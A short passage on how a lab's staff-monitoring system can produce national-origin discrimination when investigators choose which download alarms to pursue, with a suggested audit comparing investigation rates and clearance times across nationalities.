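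A lab that monitors conduct can still end up screening by national origin when someone decides which alarms to investigate. Software might flag ten people for unusual downloads, and an investigator might start with the two who have Chinese names. The lab's written rules would still look neutral. Someone outside the security team could check for this by comparing how often investigators question staff from different countries after the same kind of alarm, and how long each group waits to be cleared.
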